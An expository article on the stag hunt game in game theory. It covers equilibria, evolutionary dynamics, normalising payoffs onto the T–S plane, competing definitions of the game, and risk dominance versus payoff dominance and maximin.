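# The stag hunt game and its evolutionary dynamics: payoffs, risk and the case of equal losses

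## What the stag hunt is

The stag hunt is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Each player chooses between pursuing a large reward that requires both players (hunting a stag) and a smaller one that she can get alone (hunting a hare). The game has two stable outcomes: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both players prefer the first. Some writers call it the assurance game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. Philosophers, economists and biologists use it to study how cooperation starts and why it often fails to. Most of their work on the game concerns which of the two outcomes a group will reach and which features of the payoffs determine this.

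### From Rousseau's story to a payoff table

The name comes from a few lines in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), a speculative history of how people came to live in societies. Rousseau imagines early humans who work together only occasionally, when some immediate interest unites them. If they are hunting a deer, each man sees that he has to stay at his post. But if a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases it without scruple, even though his companions lose their deer. Rousseau's explanation is that these people hardly think about tomorrow.

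Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, described the hunt as "a story that became a game". He noted that Rousseau leaves open how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and whether two hunters might both run after the hare. The game fixes the answers by assumption. Two hunters choose at the same time, neither knowing what the other will do. A lone hunter never catches a stag, and a hare hunter gets her hare whatever her partner does. Skyrms assigned payoffs of 4 to a shared stag, 3 to a hare and 0 to hunting stag alone. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, valued a hare at 3 and a whole stag at 10, which two successful stag hunters split equally.

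Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he is shortsighted, but the hunters in the game fully understand their situation. Their only problem is that neither can be sure the other will hunt the stag.

Four letters cover every version of the game. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **She hunts stag** | R | S |
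| **She hunts hare** | T | P |

The letters come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The letters are standard, although the words fit a stag hunt badly, since a player who trusts her partner feels no temptation. The game is a stag hunt when R > T, P > S and R > P.

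In the simplest version, T and P are equal because a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms also allowed T to be somewhat higher than P, because a hare hunter whose partner has gone after the stag has no competition for the hares. The main example below is of this second kind, with R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2. Two stag hunters get 5 each, and two hare hunters get in each other's way and get 2 each. When the hunters choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

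### Best replies and equilibria

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what her partner does. In the example, if the partner hunts stag, hunting stag gives her 5 and hunting hare gives her 4, so stag is the best reply. If the partner hunts hare, stag gives her 0 and hare gives her 2, so hare is the best reply. Neither action is always better, so a sensible player's choice depends on what she expects her partner to do.

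Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing only her own. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to hare drops from 5 to 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. The mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because the stag hunter would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter would get 5 instead of 4 by switching to stag.

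There is also a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Suppose a player expects her partner to hunt stag with probability p. Stag then pays her 5p on average, and hare pays 4p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 2/3. If both players hunt stag with exactly that probability, neither can do better by changing, and so the pair of random choices is an equilibrium, which game theorists call mixed. Miękisz gives the general formula, which in the letters used here is

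p = (P − S) / (P − S + R − T).

If two hare hunters got 3 each instead of 2, the equilibrium probability p of hunting *stag* would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. This seems backwards if p describes how often a hunter chooses stag, but it makes sense if p is a belief about her partner. The economist John Harsanyi showed that one player's mixed strategy can represent the other players' uncertainty about her. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) discusses this result. On that reading, 2/3 is how confident a hunter must be that her partner will hunt stag before she does so too, and she needs more confidence when the payoff from hunting hare is higher.

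Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A game can have more than one, and the stag hunt has three. Nash's 1951 paper includes a game with two pure equilibria and a mixed one, but unlike in the stag hunt, the two players do better in different pure equilibria. Nash writes that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them but gives no details of the tests.

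One outcome is Pareto-better than another if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Both hunting stag, at 5 each, is Pareto-better than both hunting hare, at 2 each. The mixed equilibrium ranks between them, with an average of 10/3, because the players end up mismatched four times in nine. Both hunters therefore prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt stag. But this ranking does not give a player a reason to hunt stag if she expects her partner to hunt hare, since she would then get 2 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag.

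### Two neighbouring games

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one inequality. If T in the example rises from 4 to 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, hare becomes the best reply to stag as well as to hare. Mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium, and the players get 2 each instead of the 5 each they could have had. Trust does not help them, because a player who is certain that her partner will cooperate does best to defect. In the stag hunt, the same certainty is enough reason to cooperate. At the other extreme are pure coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers want to keep to the same side as each other but do not care which, so neither convention is better or safer. The stag hunt also has two conventions, but one pays more, and the hunters may have to take a risk to reach it.

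### Skyrms and the social contract

Skyrms wanted philosophers to pay less attention to the prisoner's dilemma and more to the stag hunt, which he proposed as a model of the social contract. He argued that a theory of the social contract makes sense only if the state of nature is an equilibrium, because otherwise people would drift out of it and there would be nothing to explain. Life under the contract must also be an equilibrium, or it would not last. Working to set up the contract is risky, since the effort is wasted if others hold back, while carrying on as before is safe. This makes the choice a stag hunt, with the state of nature as the hare. Reforming an existing contract has the same structure, with the status quo as the hare.

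David Hume described the same pattern in the eighteenth century. Two men row a boat together without having promised each other anything, and if one stops, the other's effort is wasted. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows what the other intends and knows that the project fails without him. Hume thought a thousand neighbours could not reach such an agreement. Skyrms acknowledged that the two-person model is limited in this respect, since actual social contracts involve far more people. The model also gives every party an equal share of the stag, which few real contracts do.

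The two games are also closer than they look. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, took a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for the lone cooperator, 3 for the lone defector and 1 for mutual defection, and let the players meet again after each round with probability 0.6. That gives 2.5 rounds on average. He allowed two strategies. One is always to defect. The other, Trigger, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then to defect for good, which is roughly what Thomas Hobbes had in mind when he warned that no society would knowingly keep a man who breaks his covenants. Two Trigger players earn 5 each over the whole game, and two defectors earn 2.5 each. When the types meet, the defector takes 3 in the first round and 1.5 over the rest, 4.5 in all, and the Trigger player gets only the 1.5. So R = 5, S = 1.5, T = 4.5 and P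 = 2.5, and the repeated dilemma is a stag hunt. (If the chance of another round is below one half, it remains a prisoner's dilemma.)

This weakens a popular answer to the prisoner's dilemma, that people cooperate because they will meet again. The prospect of meeting again makes cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection is still an equilibrium too. With these numbers, a player must be at least two-thirds sure that her partner is a Trigger player before Trigger is the better bet, the same confidence that hunting stag requires in the example above.

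### A population of hunters

Skyrms argues that the theory of rational choice does little to explain how people who all hunt hare might come to hunt stag. Each hunter would have to change her mind about what the others will do, and the theory does not explain how or why she would. He turned instead to models in which behaviour changes gradually across a population.

Nash had already sketched the basic idea in his doctoral thesis, in a passage that he never published and that few people knew about for decades. In what he called the mass-action interpretation, the players need not be rational or even know what game they are playing. Large numbers of them play it repeatedly with randomly chosen partners and learn from experience which strategies do well. A mixed strategy then describes how often a population uses each action, and no individual has to choose at random. As Kuhn and colleagues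 relate, evolutionary biologists arrived at the same picture independently in the 1970s.

A single population is enough for the stag hunt because the two roles are alike. Let x be the share of members who hunt stag, and suppose members meet in random pairs. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability x, so in the example she earns 5x on average. A hare hunter earns 4x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + 2x. When 90 per cent hunt stag, stag hunters earn 4.5 and hare hunters 3.8. When half do, stag hunters earn 2.5 and hare hunters 3. The average payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, which is again the mixed equilibrium.

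The share x can change over time because hunters copy others who did well, learn from their own results, or leave more offspring when they eat better. The replicator equation is the standard model of the last process. The only assumption needed here is that whichever action earns more becomes more common. A population then moves towards all stag if it starts above 2/3 and towards all hare if it starts below. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the process ends there, so the basin of stag is the top third of the range and the basin of hare is the rest. In Skyrms's version, with a hare worth 3 and a shared stag worth 4, the boundary is at 75 per cent, which makes the basin of hare three times the size of the basin of stag. The answer to his question is therefore that, under any process of this sort, a population close to all hare goes back to all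 hare.

The line between populations that move toward cooperation and those that move toward defection should be calculated for each game, because it is not always where one would guess. Skyrms describes a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which mice settle haystacks in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma and breed there, and scatter when the farmer takes the stacks down. If the stacks last for two generations, the number of descendants per founder makes the founders' game a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. If the mice start out equally divided, cooperators and defectors both leave 2 descendants on average. The population is then exactly on the line, and the smallest change in either direction would decide which type takes over. Skyrms writes instead that defection will take over from an equal division.

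### Why stability does not choose

Biologists use the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to test whether a behaviour can last. Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973, at first without noticing its connection with Nash's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if, against every alternative, one of two conditions holds. Either the strategy earns more against itself than the alternative earns against it, or both earn the same against the strategy and the strategy earns more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. The idea is that a few mutants who enter a population of such players will do worse than the residents and die out.

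Stag passes the test for evolutionary stability because stag earns 5 against stag, while hare earns only 4. Hare also passes, because hare earns 2 against hare, while stag earns 0. A mutant that randomises between the two earns an amount in between, so it cannot invade either population. The same reasoning works for any stag hunt, because it uses only the inequalities R > T and P > S. The mixed equilibrium is the only one that fails. Every strategy earns 10/3 against it, so the second condition decides, and the mixture earns only 14/3 against a stag-hunting mutant, while the mutant earns 5 against another like it.

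Evolutionary stability therefore rules out the mixed equilibrium and keeps both pure ones, but it doesn't show how large an invasion each can survive. In the example, a stag-hunting population withstands hare hunters until they make up a third of it, and a hare-hunting population withstands stag hunters until they make up two thirds. These fractions are the widths of the two basins of attraction, and they vary a good deal between stag hunts, as three example games show.

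| Example | R | S | T | P | Share of stag hunters above which stag pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Balanced | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Stag-favouring | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |

The games are named according to which equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction. In two-action games like these, economists call that equilibrium risk-dominant. In the stag-favouring game, stag is the better choice even when only one hunter in three hunts it. In the balanced game, two stag hunters get six times what two hare hunters get, a bigger advantage than in either of the other games. Yet a population that starts at a random value of x and shifts toward whichever strategy earns more is as likely to end up hunting hare as stag.

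## From four payoffs to two: mapping the stag-hunt region

In the balanced game, two stag hunters get six times as much as two hare hunters. If every player received 10 extra units whatever happened, the payoffs R, S, T and P would be 16, 10, 15 and 11. The ratio would drop below one and a half, but no hunter would have any reason to act differently. Removing such arbitrary features makes stag hunts easier to compare and leaves two numbers per game instead of four.

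### Removing the zero and the unit

Suppose again that a player expects her partner to hunt stag with probability p. Stag then pays her pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hare pays pT + (1 − p)P. Adding a constant c to all four payoffs raises both averages by c, so the gap between them stays the same. Multiplying all four payoffs by a positive number k multiplies the gap by k, which keeps its sign. Whichever action was better at a given p is still better, so the best replies and equilibria don't change. The same holds for symmetric games with more actions. A proof in *A One-Saddle 1/5 Approximation Algorithm for Common-Kernel Bimatrix Games* (2026) replaces every payoff u by (1 + u)/3, which reduces each gain from deviating to a third of its size and preserves the equilibria.

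Since c and k are free, they can fix two of the four payoffs. The usual choice is P = 0 and R = 1. To get there, one subtracts P from every payoff and divides by R − P, which is positive in any stag hunt. The other two payoffs become

(T − P) / (R − P) and (S − P) / (R − P).

These are the new T and S, which fully specify the game. The steps for the three example games follow, with payoffs in the order R, S, T, P.

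| Example | Original payoffs | After subtracting P | After dividing by R − P | (T, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring | 5, 0, 4, 2 | 3, −2, 2, 0 | 1, −2/3, 2/3, 0 | (2/3, −2/3) |
| Balanced | 6, 0, 5, 1 | 5, −1, 4, 0 | 1, −1/5, 4/5, 0 | (4/5, −1/5) |
| Stag-favouring | 5, 0, 2, 1 | 4, −1, 1, 0 | 1, −1/4, 1/4, 0 | (1/4, −1/4) |

A hunter loses a = R − T by hunting hare when her partner hunts stag, and b = P − S by hunting stag when her partner hunts hare. On the new scale, these deviation losses are 1 − T and −S. Hunting stag gives the higher payoff when the share of stag hunters is above x* = b/(a + b), or −S/(1 − T − S). Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, used the two rescaled losses to put experiments with quite different money payoffs on a single chart.

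They acknowledge that this assumes people behave the same when an experimenter shifts or rescales the payoffs. For simulated populations the assumption is sometimes false. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in a review of evolutionary game theory beyond the replicator equation, compared common rules for how simulated players update their strategies. Most of the rules, including copying the best-paid neighbour and switching to the best reply, give the same results after a shift or a rescaling, as long as all players have equally many neighbours. The Moran and Fermi rules are exceptions. Under the Moran rule, a player copies others with probability proportional to their payoffs, so payoffs of 5 and 4 give different odds from payoffs of 105 and 104. Under the Fermi rule, the chance of copying a neighbour follows a fixed S-shaped curve in the payoff difference, so multiplying all payoffs by ten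 can turn a nearly even chance into near certainty. Roca and his co-authors treat both changes as stronger or weaker selection, which they study separately. When some players have more neighbours than others, adding a constant to every payoff favours the better-connected players, because they collect it more often.

### The T–S plane and its borders

Every symmetric two-action game with R above P can be plotted as a point on a plane, with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide the plane into four quadrants, laid out here in their positions on the plane. "Stag" and "hare" correspond to what the literature calls cooperating and defecting.

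| | T below 1 | T above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 0** | Harmony: stag is always the better choice | Snowdrift (chicken): the best reply is to do the opposite |
| **S below 0** | Stag hunt: the best reply is to do the same | Prisoner's dilemma: hare is always the better choice |

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The harmony game contains no conflict, and *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) includes it only to complete the plane.

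Each line on the map marks where one incentive to defect begins. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, call these incentives greed and fear. Greed is the incentive to defect on a partner who cooperates, and it is present when T is above 1. Fear is the disincentive to cooperate with a partner who defects, and it is present when S is below 0. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the snowdrift game has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

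The replicator equation gives the same two lines. Modelling Dynamical Systems' *The general case* shows that a few stag hunters in a population of hare hunters multiply at rate S, so they die out exactly when S is negative. A few hare hunters among stag hunters multiply at rate T − 1 and die out when T is below 1.

The basins of attraction change gradually as the payoffs approach a border of the stag-hunt region. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a family of games with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which T runs from 1 to 5. On the map, these games lie on a horizontal line at S = −1/2, which runs from the left edge of the stag-hunt region into the prisoner's dilemma region. In the original units, the threshold is 1/(4 − T), which is one third at T = 1, one half at T = 2 and about 0.91 at T = 2.9. The basin of attraction of stag shrinks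 to nothing as T approaches 3, where hunting stag stops being the best reply to stag. At the border with harmony, the basin of hare disappears instead, because the threshold falls to 0 as S on the map rises towards 0.

The two borders meet at the corner (1, 0), where both losses are zero. Stag hunts with the same ratio of losses lie on a straight line through this corner, and they have the same x*, which depends only on that ratio. The line for x* = 1/2 is T − S = 1. Stag has the larger basin above and to the left of this line, and hare has the larger basin on the other side. Along each line, both losses grow relative to R − P, the advantage of all stag over all hare, with distance from the corner. In the balanced game, which is close to the corner, each loss is a fifth of that advantage. If a process gives different results at different points on the same line, it depends on more than the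 ratio of the losses.

Games with R = P, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, can't be placed on the plane because the rescaling would divide by zero. Games with R below P can be placed only if one swaps the names of the two actions. The usual picture shows T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, so the stag hunts fill a square with sides of length 1. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) shows the same region with R = 2, P = 1, T from 1 to 3 and S from 0 to 2. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the usual version. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) uses the standard scale but shows a larger region, with both T and S running from −1 to 2.

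### Two families with one parameter

Many treatments of the stag hunt vary only one number. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) describes a version it calls traditional, in which a successful stag hunter gets 1, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets a fixed h between 0 and 1 whatever the partner does. The deviation losses are 1 − h for stag and h for hare, so the threshold is h, and stag has the larger basin when h is less than 1/2.

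To place these games on the map, subtract h from the payoffs, which leaves R = 1 − h, S = −h and T = P = 0, and then divide by 1 − h. The result is

T = 0 and S = −h/(1 − h).

All of them lie on the line T = 0, the left edge of the usual square, but some fall below the square. A hare worth a quarter of a stag gives S = −1/3, and a hare worth half a stag gives S = −1, the bottom corner. The game Skyrms uses, with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, has h = 3/4 and S = −3. At h = 0.9, S is −9. S falls this low because payoffs are measured in units of R − P, which becomes tiny when a hare is worth nearly as much as a stag.

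Anyone who studies stag hunts by scanning the usual square will therefore miss every textbook stag hunt in which hare has the larger basin. These cases, which include Skyrms's own example, are the ones that make the game look like a hard problem.

The other family, used by Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023) in *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation*, has T = r and S = −r. As r goes from 0 to 1, the game crosses the interior of the stag-hunt square from the top left corner to the bottom right, and beyond r = 1 it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The losses are 1 − r and r, so the threshold is r. The stag-favouring and hare-favouring examples are the members of this family with r = 1/4 and r = 2/3, respectively.

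A textbook game with h = 3/4 and a game from the second family with r = 3/4 thus have the same threshold but different losses. When payoffs are scaled so that the advantage of all stag over all hare is 1, the losses are 1 and 3 in the textbook game and 1/4 and 3/4 in the other. Raising h in the textbook game increases the share of stag hunters needed and also reduces how much better off everyone would be if they all hunted stag, so if cooperation falls, either change could be responsible. In the second family the two losses always add up to the advantage, so raising r changes only how that total is divided between them.

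### Which of these games count as stag hunts

Peña and Nöldeke remark that there is surprisingly little consensus on what "cooperation" and "cooperative dilemma" mean, even for two-player games. Writers also disagree on whether a "stag hunt" allows T to be lower than P, and whether it requires hare to be the risk-dominant choice (the one with the larger basin).

Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 orders, or 12 if swapping the names of the actions doesn't count as a new order. Roca and his co-authors use Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer's classification of these 12 games. Three of the games have two stable equilibria in which both players choose the same action. If R is the payoff at the better equilibrium, the three orders are R > T > P > S, R > P > T > S and R > P > S > T. Dal Bó and colleagues count all three as stag hunts because they require only that R > T, P > S and R > P. Their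 region is the whole lower left quadrant, with no limit on the left.

Hauert and Miękisz add the condition that T is at least P, which narrows the region to the strip between T = 0 and T = 1. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* and *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* both use the strict order R > T > P > S. Read literally, this excludes the textbook version, where T equals P. Skyrms starts from that version and describes letting T be slightly higher than P as a "more inclusive usage".

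The line T = 0 matters for whether hunting stag counts as cooperation. Peña and Nöldeke call an action cooperative only if switching to it benefits the other players. Hunting stag fails that test when T is below P, because a player who switches from hare to stag then lowers the payoff of a partner who keeps hunting hare. The line matters less for which equilibrium a population reaches, because no equilibrium appears or disappears there and the formula for the threshold is the same on both sides. For that question, the broader definition is more natural.

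Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, reserve the name "stag hunt" for games with T at least 0, but argue that early human foragers were playing a game to the left of the line. People who care about their reputation would rather be cheated than be seen to cheat, which pushes T below S. They call the resulting game, with the order R > P > S > T, coordination-II. As they note, this order alone keeps the threshold below one half, so stag always has the larger basin.

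The second disagreement concerns risk. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* defined the game as one with a payoff-dominant equilibrium and a different, risk-dominant one. On the map, this keeps only the stag hunts below the line T − S = 1. The article called similar games with no risk-dominant equilibrium "assurance games", and its example had R = 2, S = 0 and T = P = 1. The two losses are equal there, so the game lies on the line, at (0, −1). These definitions leave no name for the games above the line, including the stag-favouring example, because their risk-dominant equilibrium is also stag. They also conflict with the older use of "assurance game" and "stag hunt" as synonyms.

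Hare is not always risk-dominant in a stag hunt, though it is easy to assume so. Roca and his co-authors illustrate the game with R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2 and describe hunting hare as its risk-dominant equilibrium. But both losses are 1, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, and the game sits at (3/4, −1/4), again exactly on the line. The broad definition of the stag hunt leaves open how often hare is the riskier or the safer bet, while a definition that requires hare to be risk-dominant fixes the answer in advance.

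### What "half of all stag hunts" means

In the usual square, the line T − S = 1 runs diagonally and divides the stag hunts into two equal triangles. Stag has the larger basin in half of the square's area, but this doesn't establish that it has the larger basin in half of all stag hunts. Roca and his co-authors similarly summarise their simulations by averaging the final level of cooperation over each quadrant. For a large well-mixed population that starts equally divided between stag and hare, the average over the stag-hunt square is one half.

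That figure depends on the window plotted, and no window is the natural choice because the stag-hunt region has no lower or left edge. In the window from −1 to 2, the stag hunts fill a rectangle twice as wide, and all the games in the added part favour stag, so the share favouring stag rises to three quarters. If T instead stays between 0 and 1 and S extends down to −3, far enough to include Skyrms's game, the share falls to one sixth.

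Huertas-Rosero's *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games* maps the games without fixing R and P or limiting the plot to a window of payoff values. It subtracts the average of the four payoffs from each payoff, then rescales the resulting vector to length 1. Every game except the trivial one with four equal payoffs then becomes a point on the surface of a sphere. Comparisons between pairs of payoffs divide the sphere into 24 identical triangles, one for each order of the payoffs. Games with two symmetric pure equilibria cover six triangles, a quarter of the surface, and R is above P in three of them.

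Those three triangles are the stag hunts in the broad sense, and the split between stag and hare can be worked out without integration. In the triangle with R > P > S > T, stag always has the larger basin, because R − T must exceed P − S. In each of the other two, reversing the order of the payoffs pairs every game that favours stag with one that favours hare, so they split evenly. Stag is therefore favoured in two thirds of the combined area. With the stricter definition, only the triangle R > T > P > S remains, and the share falls to one half.

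| How one picks the stag hunts | Share in which stag has the larger basin |
|---|---|
| T from 0 to 1, S from −1 to 0 | 1/2 |
| T from −1 to 1, S from −1 to 0 | 3/4 |
| T from 0 to 1, S from −3 to 0 | 1/6 |
| Sphere, broad definition | 2/3 |
| Sphere, T at least P | 1/2 |
| Textbook version, h evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 1/2 |

Using a sphere avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but area on a sphere is no better than area on a plane as a guide to how often people or animals face a given game. A share of this kind describes a way of sampling games. Which side of the line T − S = 1 a single game falls on does not depend on the sampling, and shifting or rescaling the payoffs cannot change it.

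Dal Bó and colleagues gathered earlier experiments that used 18 different sets of payoffs. Hare had the larger basin in 14 of these sets, and stag in only two. Their list has 22 entries because some sets of payoffs appear more than once. Half of the entries lie exactly on the textbook line T = 0, and 14 fall outside the usual square, so a simulation confined to that square leaves out most of the stag hunts on their list.

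## Which equilibrium is better, which is riskier and which is safest

Economists call the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction risk-dominant, but John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the term for a different problem. They asked what two rational people should do in a game played once, with no shared history and no way to make a binding agreement. Their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, compares equilibria by payoff and by risk. A very cautious player might ignore both comparisons and choose the action with the best worst-case payoff.

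### Three ways to compare stag and hare

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player gets more in it than in the other one. In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always the one where both players hunt stag, because R is greater than P by definition.

Risk dominance compares the equilibria by what each player would lose by being the only one to switch. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant, which means it is the less risky of the two.

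The maximin choice is the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. It takes no account of how likely the worst case is.

| Example (R, S, T, P) | Payoff-dominant | Losses a, b | Risk-dominant | Worst payoff from stag, from hare | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring (5, 0, 4, 2) | stag | 1, 2 | hare | 0, 2 | hare |
| Balanced (6, 0, 5, 1) | stag | 1, 1 | neither | 0, 1 | hare |
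| Stag-favouring (5, 0, 2, 1) | stag | 3, 1 | stag | 0, 1 | hare |

Stag is payoff-dominant and hare is the maximin choice in all three games, so only risk dominance tells them apart.

### Two derivations of risk dominance

Each player loses a by leaving the equilibrium where both hunt stag, and b by leaving the one where both hunt hare. The products of the two players' losses are therefore a² and b². Since a and b are positive, a² is larger than b² whenever a − b is positive. In the three examples, the products are 1 and 4, 1 and 1, and 9 and 1.

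Multiplying the losses instead of adding them matters when the players' payoffs differ, because it keeps the choice of units from affecting the result. Suppose a and b are 1 and 3 for one hunter, and 2 and 1 for the other. The products are 2 for stag and 3 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. If the second hunter's payoffs are measured in a unit a tenth of the size, her losses become 20 and 10. The products become 20 and 30, so hare is still risk-dominant. The sums, however, change from 3 for stag and 4 for hare to 21 and 13, so adding the losses would switch the result from hare to stag.

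Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four conditions, which van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out for games with two players, two actions and two pure equilibria:

1. In every game, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither does.
2. If the game is symmetric but the players prefer different equilibria, neither risk-dominates.
3. Two games with the same best replies get the same verdict.
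4. Raising a player's payoff at one equilibrium tips a tie in its favour, and never costs it a dominance it already had.

The proof uses each player's threshold, which is how confident she must be that her partner will choose stag before stag is her better choice. In the games covered by condition 2, the two thresholds add up to 1. Condition 3 extends the tie to every other game whose thresholds add up to 1, and condition 4 determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant in the remaining games. Stag is risk-dominant when the thresholds add up to less than 1, which is algebraically equivalent to the comparison of products. In a stag hunt both thresholds are x*, so stag is risk-dominant when x* is below one half.

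A criterion that meets condition 3 cannot depend on how far R is above P, because best replies depend only on the deviation losses. Payoff dominance compares R with P directly, so it does not meet the condition.

The other derivation starts with a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Her average payoff is (R + S)/2 from stag and (T + P)/2 from hare. The first minus the second is (a − b)/2, so she hunts stag if a is larger than b. The averages are 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare in the hare-favouring game, 3 for both in the balanced game, and 2.5 for stag and 1.5 for hare in the stag-favouring game.

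Harsanyi and Selten's assumption differs slightly from the coin flip. In their account, a player supposes that her partner gives some probability z to "stag" being the solution of the game, and that he hunts stag if z is above x*. She doesn't know z, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then expects him to hunt stag with probability 1 − x*, and she should do the same if 1 − x* is above x*. This probability is 1/3 in the hare-favouring game, where she would need 2/3, and 3/4 in the stag-favouring game, where she needs only 1/4. The result is always the same as with the coin flip, because both depend on whether x* is below one half.

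### Why the safe choice can be the wrong bet

The worst payoff from hunting stag is S, and the worst from hunting hare is the lower of T and P. Since P is above S in every stag hunt, hare is the maximin choice whenever T is also above S. Under the stricter definition, T is at least P, so hare is always the maximin choice, even when stag is risk-dominant. In the stag-favouring example, a hunter who thinks her partner is only 30 per cent likely to hunt stag does better on average with stag, although hare guarantees her 1 and stag guarantees her nothing.

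Some papers treat being risk-dominant and having the better worst case as the same thing. In the balanced example, the losses are equal, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca use the same payoffs in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, but call hare risk-dominant because it has the largest guaranteed minimum. They also find that, in the limit where members play very many games between replacements, the population goes to all stag from any starting share of stag players above one half, and to all hare from any share below. This is consistent with neither equilibrium being risk-dominant. If "risk-dominant" meant "having the better worst case", hare would be risk-dominant in every strict stag hunt, and the term could not explain why some of these games favour stag.

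### When stag is also the safe choice

Under the broader definition, T can be below P, and if it is low enough, stag also has the better worst case. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) calls an equilibrium super-dominant if it is at least as good as the other on both payoff dominance and maximin, and strictly better on one. In a stag hunt, stag is super-dominant when S is at least T. For example, if R = 5, S = 1, T = 0 and P = 2, the lowest possible payoff is 1 for a stag hunter and 0 for a hare hunter.

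On the T–S plane, these games lie on or above the line S = T. Since S is negative, T is negative too, so they all lie outside the strict region. The games above the line are Bairagya and Chakraborty's coordination-II games. Stag is risk-dominant in every game on or above the line.

Super-dominance matters when players care about the spread of their payoffs as well as the average. Mohammadi and her co-authors model this with the entropic risk measure, which values an uncertain payoff X at (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of exp(βX). For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β describes players who dislike risk and a positive β players who seek it. The threshold becomes

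x* = (exp(βP) − exp(βS)) / (exp(βR) − exp(βT) + exp(βP) − exp(βS)).

With β = 0 this is the usual formula. The table applies it to four games.

| Game (R, S, T, P) | x* at β = −1 | x* at β = 0 | x* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare-favouring (5, 0, 4, 2) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Balanced (6, 0, 5, 1) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Stag-favouring (5, 0, 2, 1) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Super-dominant (5, 1, 0, 2) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

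When T is above S, as in the first three games, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the threshold falls from 1 to 0 as β rises, so enough dislike of risk turns any of these games into one that favours hare. When stag is super-dominant, the threshold stays below one half for every β, because the interval from S to P lies inside the interval from T to R, and no stretching or squeezing of the payoff scale can make the inner interval longer than the outer one.

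This applies to payoffs in money or meat. Game theorists usually treat payoffs as utilities, which already include a player's attitude to risk. In that case, β = 0 is the right value.

### Should rational players hunt stag?

In the hare-favouring game, payoff dominance selects stag and risk dominance selects hare. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that selects one outcome in every game, so they had to rank the two criteria, and they put payoff dominance first. They assumed that rational players can count on each other to see that both gain from stag.

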